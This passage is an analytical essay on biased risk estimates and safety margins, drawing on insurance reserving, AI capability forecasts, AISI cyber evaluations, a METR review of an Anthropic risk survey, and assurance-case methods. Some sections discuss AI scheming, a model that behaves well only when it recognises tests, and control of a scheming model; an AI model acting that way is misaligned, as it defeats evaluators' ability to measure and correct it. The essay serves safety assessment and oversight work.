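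Even if a method is unbiased, its risk estimates can be too low on average for the models a developer releases, because the developer chooses models with low estimates. As an invented example, suppose half of a developer's models have a true yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 and the other half 16 in 10,000. Each estimate is equally likely to be half the true risk or one and a half times it, so the errors average out. The developer releases every model with an estimate below 10 in 10,000, which includes all the safer models and the half of the riskier ones that it underestimated. The released models have an average estimate of 6 in 10,000 but an average true risk of about 8.7 in 10,000. Insurers have a similar problem, since a company that underestimates a customer's claims will quote the lowest price and win the business.

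### The hindsight test

Insurers can look for bias with a hindsight test, which compares past estimates with what later happened. In this invented example, an insurer keeps re-estimating the total cost of one year's accidents as claims come in:

| End of year | Paid so far ($ million) | Reserve for the rest | Estimated total | Change from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | – |
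| 2 | 45 | 59 | 104 | +4 |
| 3 | 68 | 42 | 110 | +10 |
| 4 | 88 | 27 | 115 | +15 |
| 5 | 101 | 17 | 118 | +18 |
| 8 | 119 | 1 | 120 | +20 |

The insurer had already paid $20 million when it set its first reserve, so it needed another $100 million but held only $80 million. A 10% margin would have added $8 million, less than half the shortfall.

Repeated revisions in the same direction can also be a sign of bias. A best estimate should already include everything the insurer expects to learn, so nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. If both were equally likely, five rises in a row would happen about once in 32 times. One such run may still result from a single piece of bad news that emerged slowly, so an insurer needs to compare many years of business before it concludes that its method is biased.

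### American insurers, 1997 to 2001

In the late 1990s, American insurers were competing hard on price. PropertyCasualty360's *Time is running out for balance sheet repairs* (2005) attributes the later shortfalls to those low prices, wider cover, medical inflation, and "social" inflation (roughly, growing litigation and larger jury awards).

ISO, an insurance data company, estimated that the industry's reserves at the end of 2001 were $25 billion to $45 billion too low, excluding asbestos and pollution claims (Insurance Journal, *ISO Reports Record 2001 Underwriting Losses, Poor Investment Results*, 2002). The rating agency Standard & Poor's examined the 25 largest groups and found that 56% of them were short by more than 5% of their reserves. Its director Mark Puccia complained that many insurers "continue to resist the strong evidence" (Insurance Journal, *S&P’s Report Examines P/C Insurers’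 Loss Deficiencies*, 2002).

A 5% margin would therefore have been too small for 14 of the 25 groups. An average company had enough capital to cover the gap. Insurance Journal (2003) reports that the investment bank Cochran, Caronia & Co. put the shortfall on commercial business from 1997 to 2001 at $13 billion to $20 billion, or 10% to 15% of the capital behind that business. But the losses were uneven, and several reinsurers had to stop selling new policies because of them. The industry added $17 billion to its reserves in 2002, and the consultancy Conning still thought the reserves for those years were too low (Insurance Journal (2003)).

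*The Cycle Survival Kit*, by Archer-Lock, Fisher and colleagues, found that managers' reluctance to report losses was not the only cause of these errors. It compared British insurers' first estimates with later ones and found a cycle that closely matched the American one. Insurers in both countries set aside too little around 1989, too much around 1993, and too little again around 1999. In one part of the British market, mainly in London, the first estimates were more than 30% off at each peak and trough. At those points, a 10% margin would have covered less than a third of any shortfall and added to any excess.

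Archer-Lock and colleagues then applied standard actuarial methods with no human judgement after the initial set-up, and the cycle still appeared. For marine insurance, it was larger than in the companies' own estimates. The methods therefore probably caused part of the error, although the working party did not test whether managers had also skewed the figures.

One standard method assumes that claims will develop as they did before. If claims known after one year have usually been 40% of the eventual total, the actuary multiplies the latest first-year claims by 2.5. But if insurers have loosened their terms to attract customers and claims now take longer to arrive, only 32 of an eventual 100 might appear in the first year. The method then gives 80, which is 20% too low even though the actuary calculated it honestly. Archer-Lock and colleagues suspected that something like this happens when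 competition is fierce, but their data could neither confirm nor rule it out.

### Long-term care

Long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes and help at home, often decades after the customer buys the policy. In January 2018 General Electric announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion, mainly because of such policies. It also planned to add about $15 billion over seven years to the reserves that its state regulator required (GE). The two figures follow different accounting rules, so neither shows exactly how wrong the old estimate was.

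GE had taken on about 300,000 of the policies from other insurers and kept them after the 2008 financial crisis, when it sold much of its financial business. Fox Business' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake* traces the industry's trouble to prices that insurers miscalculated decades earlier. Other companies had already discovered the same problem, and insurers had taken $10.5 billion of pre-tax charges in recent years.

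GE tested every year whether the reserves were adequate, according to its slides for investors (GE, 2018). When claims kept rising faster than expected, it rebuilt all the curves that predict the cost of care and had two independent actuarial firms review the work. "We underappreciated the risk in this book", the company told investors (GE, 2018). It had kept the policies because it thought letting them run off gradually would pay better than selling them.

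The assumptions that failed were mostly about trends, and errors in trends compound. Take a claim 20 years away, with invented figures. The insurer assumes that people's health will improve enough to cut the cost of care by 1.5% a year, and that its investments will earn 6%. If health does not improve and the investments earn 4%, the insurer needs almost twice as much money today:

(1 / 0.985^20) × (1.06 / 1.04)^20 ≈ 1.35 × 1.46 ≈ 1.98

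A 10% margin would have covered about a tenth of that gap. Covering all of it would have required doubling the reserve.

When GE later tested the reserves again, the net charge was only $82 million before tax, even though GE had made large changes to its assumptions about health improvement and the discount rate (GE). The NRC's rule for reactors, which adds up errors regardless of direction, would have revealed these changes, which a hindsight test of the total alone would have missed.

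### Health insurers that held more than enough

American health insurers, by contrast, have tended to set reserves that turned out too high. *Claims Reserve Margin in the Health Annual Statement* (Lang and McLeRoy, 2023) compared each insurer's year-end reserve with the insurer's own restated figure a year later, using between 733 and 856 annual statements for each year from 2016 to 2021. Weighted by membership, the average reserve was 20.1% higher than the claims turned out to require in the years other than 2020, and 23.1% higher in 2020, when Covid-19 made claims harder to predict.

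In dental insurance, however, about a quarter of companies had margins of 0.2% or less. Lang and McLeRoy could not tell deliberate margins from estimates that were too high by mistake, and they assumed that the restated figures included little deliberate margin.

These actuaries aim high on purpose because they have to allow for moderately adverse conditions. Their job is also easier, because most health claims settle within months. An actuary whose estimate is 10% too low will find out next year and can correct the method, whereas GE waited decades to find out. Still, uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the size of the margins. Large insurers pool more claims, so they should need smaller percentage margins. But the figures for Medicare plans, the government-backed cover for older Americans, suggest that larger insurers had larger margins. The average weighted by membership was 29.3%,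 while the median company had 18.6%.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies from one estimate to the next and averages out over many of them. Bias is error that keeps leaning the same way. A margin is meant for noise. The insurer in the earlier example expected claims of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and held 110 to have a 75% chance of paying them. If its estimate is biased, the same reserve gives much less protection:

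| True expected claims | Chance that a reserve of 110 is enough |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75% |
| 110 | 50% |
| 120 | 25% |
| 130 | 9% |

Suppose an insurer estimates its claims at 100, adds a margin of 10, and then learns that its true expected claims are 120. It should raise the estimate to 120 rather than increase the margin to 30. If it increased the margin, anyone who subtracted that margin would get the wrong best estimate. The insurer might also release the extra 20 as uncertainty fell, even though it would still need that money to pay claims.

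It is hard to know how much bias there is. The 14 of 25 insurers that were short at the same time were all affected by the same price war and the same inflation, so they may be closer to one piece of evidence than to 14. In the years afterwards, the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods found that reserves for 2003 to 2007 were too high and those for 2008 to 2010 too low, according to Business Insurance's *Property/casualty insurer reserves deficient by $2.7 billion*. For 2001 to 2010 as a whole, the shortfall was only 0.5%. An insurer that had permanently raised its estimates by the full error of the late 1990s would have overshot for the next five years.

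Actuaries' standard way to avoid overreacting to past errors is to correct for only part of them. The share they correct for is n / (n + k), where n is the number of independent periods of experience and k is larger when errors vary widely from one period to the next. If k is 2, an insurer whose estimate was 12% too low in its only period would raise its next estimate by a third of that, or 4%. After six periods that were each 12% too low, it would raise the estimate by three quarters of that, or 9%.

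Noise can also be larger than it looks. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* compared the ranges from several common reserving models with what insurers eventually paid, and every model's ranges appeared too narrow. So a margin at a stated percentile may be too small even when the central estimate is right.

### Forecasts of AI progress

No AI developer can run a hindsight test on its estimates of catastrophic risk, because there have been no catastrophes to compare them with. There is a record for forecasts of what AI can do, which feed into those estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own:

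| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
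| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd expected faster progress than most. Three of his five formal forecasts came within his stated range, and the other two were much too low.

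Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid takeoff, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later revised this to about 75%. However, the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

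The misses show less bias than their number suggests, because many of them share a cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a slow start is weak evidence of what comes next. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Hindsight tests are meant to expose such mistakes, and he would not have learned either lesson by adding a margin to his forecasts.

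Underestimating capabilities also doesn't necessarily mean underestimating harm by the same amount. Most of the same forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. A developer that doubled its estimates of harm because capabilities had grown twice as fast as expected might be changing estimates that didn't need correcting.

### Capabilities that testers missed

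Government testers have been caught out too. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

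Doubling every eight months means growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9. A developer that had used the November figure to allow for a year of progress would have needed a margin more than twice as large three months later. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. That check covers noise in the data, but it could not show that the next two models would depart from the trend.

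In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. A model had first broken into one of AISI's small, weakly defended networks only that April. Zero Energy had taken five months to build, and it had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

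The result is limited evidence about real-world attacks because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. But it is good evidence that well-informed people with no product to sell can underestimate how quickly AI improves. De Zoete did not put a number on "a lot longer", so nobody can work out how large the error was. If AISI had first recorded a probability that the network would survive six months, it could use the result to adjust its next forecast.

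Testers can also underestimate a model they already have. For its trend, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and the sixth every time without it. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

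AISI discloses the limit on its testing budget and warns that the resulting scores understate what models can do. A developer that used such a score as the best estimate in its safety case would predictably underestimate its model's capabilities. It should test with a larger budget and revise the estimate, because adding a margin instead would mean guessing the size of a shortfall it could have measured.

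### Sixteen employees and one survey

In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Most of its tests for this risk had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most detailed outside account of how such an estimate can go wrong.

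The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer, so sixteen such answers cannot show that a risk is very low.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement.

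Following up only the high answers creates bias even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose three people misread the question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. Following up with the first three corrects their errors but leaves the low ones in place. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. It was more worried about the missing low options and about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work at all. Its own experiments with software developers had made it sceptical that they can. The wording may also have pushed answers down. Staff read that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

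METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation of research does not rule out an enormous speedup, because AI could, for example, run every experiment while people chose the direction.

Still, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence (METR). So this is not a case of an estimate that turned out too optimistic, but Anthropic's method could have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

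Adding a margin would not have fixed the method, because if the survey cannot distinguish 0.1% from 40%, the developer has no sensible number to multiply. METR suggested offering an answer such as "below 1%" or letting staff enter any percentage, asking more people, and wording the questions neutrally.

### Who should make the estimate?

The record only partly supports relying on someone independent for estimates. Many insurers resisted evidence that their reserves were too low, and GE brought in outside actuaries for its review. But independent actuaries who used the standard methods in 1999 would have made much the same error as the insurers. Among AI forecasters, the superforecasters had the least to gain from any particular answer but were among the least accurate, while company leaders were among the most accurate.

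Company leaders know things that outsiders do not, such as how the next model is doing in training. But leaders who want to impress investors have reason to predict rapid progress, while their company has reason to conclude in a safety case that its model is not yet dangerous. If a company tells investors that its model will do most of its engineers' work within a year, but assumes in its safety case that the model cannot replace a junior researcher, reviewers can point to the discrepancy, and the company needs to explain it.

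Developers will have to do much of the measuring, since they have the models and the usage records, but the estimate should come from at least two sources. An outside evaluator could see the same data and write down its own figure before seeing the developer's, because people who start from another figure tend to stay close to it. The evaluator also needs freedom to publish. Anthropic did not redact METR's review but could have vetoed it, and METR wants future arrangements to let developers redact reviews but not veto them.

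Both sides could then attach forecasts that can be checked within months, such as the number of serious attempts at misuse, the share that get past the safeguards, or the next model's score on a given test. A developer that kept a record of these forecasts could use it as evidence of past accuracy, which the EU Code refers to. If most of its forecasts were too low, it would have to raise the estimate before setting a margin.

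## Can the uncertainty in an AI safety case be measured well enough to replace a margin?

A developer that has corrected its estimate for bias still has to state how uncertain the estimate is. If it could measure all of that uncertainty, it could include it in the mean and the spread, and would not need a separate margin for the unknown. It can come fairly close to measuring all the uncertainty in some kinds of test result, but the uncertainty in a whole safety case is much harder to measure, because the case also depends on claims about attackers, staff and the tests themselves.

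### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and the safeguards hold every time. If the attacks are independent and each has the same probability p of getting through, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. (The 59-run rule for reactors uses the same arithmetic.)

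To get a best estimate, the developer also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over failure rates that represents what it believed before the tests. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the mean failure rate after n trials without a failure is 1/(n + 2), or 0.33% here. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17% from the same test results.

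Neither figure is close to a typical risk threshold. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. Both figures also apply only to attacks like those in the tests. Suppose 270 of the 300 test attacks were simple and 30 were sophisticated, but half of real attacks are sophisticated. The 30 sophisticated tests give an upper bound of 9.5% for such attacks, so the bound for the real mixture is about 4.8%. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to estimate the bound when use differs from testing in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. But if 5% of real attacks use a method that nobody tested, the data cannot rule out an overall failure rate of 5%, and attackers will look for such methods.

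Repetition causes a similar problem. If the 300 attacks consist of 30 attacks in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent trials and the bound is again 9.5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can build their doubts about independence into the bound.

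A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but it recognises 98% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 1 test in 1,000 and have a 74% chance of passing all 300, even though its true failure rate is five times the supposed upper bound.

Even a sound result can go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on models that an outside supplier can update without notice, so the model in use may no longer be the one the developer tested.

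### The worst prior that fits

Few people could defend a complete prior, so researchers in software reliability developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) begins with a simple case in which an expert makes a single claim about how likely a system is to fail.

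In an invented case of this kind, engineers are 90% sure that a safeguard fails at most once in 100,000 attacks, but have no view on how often it fails if they are wrong. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% on the safeguard always failing. The mean failure rate is then about 1 in 10.

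The safeguard now passes 300 independent tests. A safeguard that always fails could not pass any, so under this prior the 10% doubt disappears and the mean falls to 1 in 100,000. Engineers who chose the prior because it looked cautious would then be as optimistic as if they had never had any doubt.

The worst prior after the tests puts the 10% on a failure rate b that is high enough to matter but low enough to survive 300 tests. The mean is then

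(0.9 × 0.00001 × 0.99999^300 + 0.1 × b × (1 − b)^300) / (0.9 × 0.99999^300 + 0.1 × (1 − b)^300)

This is highest when b is about 1 in 290:

| Failure rate in the 10% case | Mean before the tests | Mean after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fails 1 time in 290 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 7,100 |

The prior that initially looked far less cautious gives a final estimate 14 times higher. With that prior, the tests reduce the chance that the safeguard is bad only from 10% to 3.8%.

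With this method, the engineers don't have to invent the rest of the prior, but the result still depends on the 90%. If they could defend only 50%, the worst mean after the tests would be about 1 in 1,100. Somebody has to justify that first belief without using the 300 tests, because the calculation already includes them.

### Combining doubts

Much of a safety case consists of claims that no trials have tested. For example, a developer may claim that its staff would notice a new kind of attack and that its managers would then shut the model down. Assessors can give each claim a confidence, which is their own probability that it is true, and combine these into a confidence in the conclusion.

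Suppose the conclusion needs every claim to be true, and the assessors are 95% sure of each. The safest method is to add up the chances that each claim is false, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed that sum, however the claims are related. If the claims are independent, the assessors can multiply their confidence in each one instead. If the claims are either all true or all false, the conclusion is as certain as any one of them.

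| Number of claims | Adding the doubts | Multiplying the confidences | All true or false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

With 20 claims, the assessors can be certain only that their confidence should be between 0% and 95%. A real safety case may have many more claims.

### A cyber safety case in numbers

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence for part of an AI safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyber-attacks. Under this method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence weak, and either resolve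 them or accept what is left as a small residual risk. They calculate a probability only after completing these steps.

The part that Barrett and colleagues calculated concludes that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They chose these figures for illustration:

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence that the evidence applies | Product |
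|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the model offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They were also 80% confident that the three steps would follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven confidence levels gives 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so adding them doesn't guarantee any minimum level of confidence.

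To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the seven elements are only a small part of a full case. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because each claim lowers the total only if the developer writes it down.

The starting figures are also a problem. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used a panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability and could revise it after seeing a summary of the others' answers, for up to five rounds. On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's users. Of the eight defeaters it then judged in the cyber template, the panel gave seven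 a 62% to 73% chance of being valid. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times and considered it a strength that its answers varied little. But copies of one model probably share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but no one knows whether a company would really shut down a profitable model.

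Barrett and colleagues concluded that numerical confidence is hard to justify but that calculating it can improve a safety case. For example, resolving the doubt about detection would raise the 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A team can use that comparison to decide what to investigate first, even if it trusts none of the three figures.

### Six answers from the same three figures

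In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the inventors of the method withdrew their general recommendation of both calculations. They now choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, their formulas include:

| How the claims relate | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
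| Nothing known (adding the doubts) | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | 85% |
| Each covers the same doubts, some more fully than others | 90% |
| Each is independent support for the whole conclusion | 99.7% |

The third row needs two extra judgements about how likely each later claim is if the earlier ones are true. The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the formula, so the choice of formula matters far more than a few points of confidence in any one claim.

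The new formulas do not help with the cyber example. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each of its three steps depends on the one before, so multiplying them was the right method after all.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for combining independent support also has a weakness, because adding support can lower the confidence in a claim when it shouldn't. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about some software and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they leave a doubt of 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, which gives 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. If the tests would still justify 95% when the methods overlap, the answer should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

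### When the formulas mislead

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines twelve earlier techniques and gives examples of implausible results from nine of them. In one example, a system has 21 hazards and good evidence that its makers have dealt with each. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence, and the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other hazards outweighed it. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08.

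Another technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when the assessors were 85% sure they had found all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86% confidence. A third technique used a questionnaire about whether there was information on the engineers' competence. Because a record of incompetence counts as information, a list of hazards that one incompetent engineer wrote and another checked could get the highest score.

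Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not accept these arguments, because assessors must first judge every claim to be true. They also multiply by the confidence that the list of hazards is complete, so raising that confidence from 85% to 99.9% would raise the result from 76.5% to 89.9%. This is a good answer to the extreme cases, but it relies mostly on human judgement before the calculation starts, and people are not very consistent in such judgements. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, students who assessed the same argument twice typically changed their answer by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale.

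Graydon and Holloway wanted proponents to show that different assessors get similar results, that equivalent arguments get similar scores, and that systems with low scores have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby instead offer worked examples, and recommend their figures mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is worthwhile. But a developer that wants to replace a margin with such a figure needs the figure to be accurate in absolute terms.

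### From 3% to 0.25%

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies probably will not produce "high-assurance" safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He defined high assurance as showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, over its lifetime, is below about 0.25%. He gave leading companies a less than 20% chance of doing this if such AI arrived within four years.

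One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect its models from the most capable governments. The other is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Greenblatt thought scheming fairly likely before seeing any evidence. He gave about a 15% chance that everything researchers could learn about a model would turn out to be favourable, and in that case he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming to 3%.

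That would still be far too high. If we assume that an uncontrolled schemer would cause a catastrophe, odds of 3 to 97 have to fall to 0.25 to 99.75. That takes further evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Greenblatt's figure is 13 to 1, which brings the risk to 0.24%. A test that every safe model passes would have to catch about 92% of schemers to provide that much evidence. Four such tests that each catch half of schemers would also be enough if they were independent, but a schemer that fools the first test will probably fool the others. Developers also have few confirmed schemers to use in measuring how well a test works.

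The company could instead argue that it can control the model even if the model is scheming. Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that the company could not reduce risk tenfold this way without becoming uncompetitive.

These are one person's probabilities, and he stressed that estimates of scheming depend heavily on the prior. He thought other respected experts might be two to four times as optimistic. Someone who started from 0.75% instead of 3% would need evidence of only 3 to 1. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every test result but disagree on whether the company had met the limit.

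Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, and thought that the more responsible ones often should, because stopping alone would leave AI development to others. He considered risk analysis more useful than a safety case in that situation. Outsiders learn little from a company's failure to prove that a risk is below 0.25%, but an estimate of 5% gives them a reason to act.

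Feakins and colleagues see Greenblatt's criticism as a symptom of how AI researchers have used safety cases. They warn of "paper safety", where a document only approves what the developer has already decided to do. They argue that aerospace engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that a record of test planes that did not crash is only part of the argument. They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used because it gives evidence for the claim that there is no risk from new kinds of cyber-attack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

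Feakins and colleagues' approach would give developers more kinds of evidence, such as records of how they changed the training to limit dangerous abilities. This could help with Greenblatt's problem if the new evidence does not share the tests' weaknesses. But developers would still have to judge how much a change in training reduces the risk, and AI researchers understand the effects of training on a model much less well than engineers understand the effects of a design change on an engine. The approach is a better way to build the argument, but it does not supply the missing 13 to 1.

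### What a margin implies

Adding a margin seems natural when nobody can measure the doubt about an argument, and the IAEA still accepts a conservative approach where knowledge is limited. The objection is that without that measurement nobody can justify the size of the margin, so a factor of ten is no better founded than a factor of a thousand.

A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend helps to connect the two views:

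total risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if the argument is wrong)

where P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. (The figures are invented.) The mean risk then depends almost entirely on P:

| Confidence in the argument | Mean risk per year | Multiple of the safety case's figure |
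|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 in 9,100 | 11 |
| 95% | 1 in 2,000 | 51 |
| 80% | 1 in 500 | 201 |

On these figures, a developer that multiplies its estimate by ten is implicitly claiming to be about 99% sure of its argument. Reviewers can ask it to defend that claim, and after the cyber example they should be sceptical. The objectors are right that the developer cannot calculate the correct multiple, because both P and the risk if the argument is wrong are judgements. But a developer that adds no margin is implicitly claiming to be certain of its argument, which is harder to defend than any level of confidence in the table.

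This allowance belongs in the best estimate because it only brings the figure up to the mean. It can replace a margin for doubt about the argument if the developer can give honest values for both judgements. If the developer can give only a range, such as 80% to 99%, the mean could be anywhere from 11 to 201 times the original figure. The decision-maker then has to choose how cautious to be within that range, which reintroduces a margin.

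A developer may find it easier to reduce the damage from a wrong argument than to become more certain that the argument is right. If a limited release and a quick shutdown lowered the risk in the bad case from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the multiple at 95% confidence would fall from 51 to about 6. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest relying more on resilience where nobody can foresee the harm. The shutdown would need its own evidence, though, because their panel gave a 67% chance to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down.

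## What would a safety case that reports both look like?

A developer can report its best estimate and still be cautious, provided readers can see where the estimate ends and the caution begins. For the earlier four-factor example, the main page of such a safety case might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean yearly risk | 6.8 in 10,000 |
| Distribution | Median of 1 in 10,000, with a 5% chance that the risk is above 25 in 10,000 |
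| Cautious assumptions still in the mean | None |
| Favourable assumptions still in the mean | The four factors are independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the mean would be 120 in 10,000 |
| Margin on the total | A factor of 3 |
| Mean with margin | 20 in 10,000 |
| Threshold | 10 in 10,000 (the regulator's figure) |
| Decision | No release yet |
| Hindsight test | An outside reviewer checks 20 forecasts on 30 June 2027 |

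The assumption of independence matters more here than the margin. If the developer sees even a 10% chance that the factors are that strongly correlated, the mean should include that chance, which raises it to about 18 in 10,000, too high to pass even without a margin. The calculations below assume that the developer has good evidence of independence.

### What exists and what is new

Most of these entries have a precedent in insurance or nuclear safety, but using them together for AI is a proposal.

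| Part | Existing practice | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and distribution | Insurers report means, and reactor operators calculate distributions | Report both before each release |
| List of assumptions | American health actuaries disclose implicit conservatism | Add the effect of removing each assumption, including the favourable ones |
| One margin on the total | European and Australian insurers | State its size as a factor |
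| Threshold from outside | The NRC sets the temperature limit for reactor fuel | A regulator sets the tolerable risk |
| Rule for changing the margin | American life actuaries explain changes every year | Fix the rule before anyone knows the next estimate |
| Hindsight test | Insurers compare reserves with claims | Test forecasts of common events, since catastrophes are too rare |

AI developers' own documents differ most from this format on the size of the margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. METR does not present it as sufficient to make risks acceptable. Its margin clause closely follows the Code's and calls for margins "appropriate for each systemic risk", but has no space to state their size.

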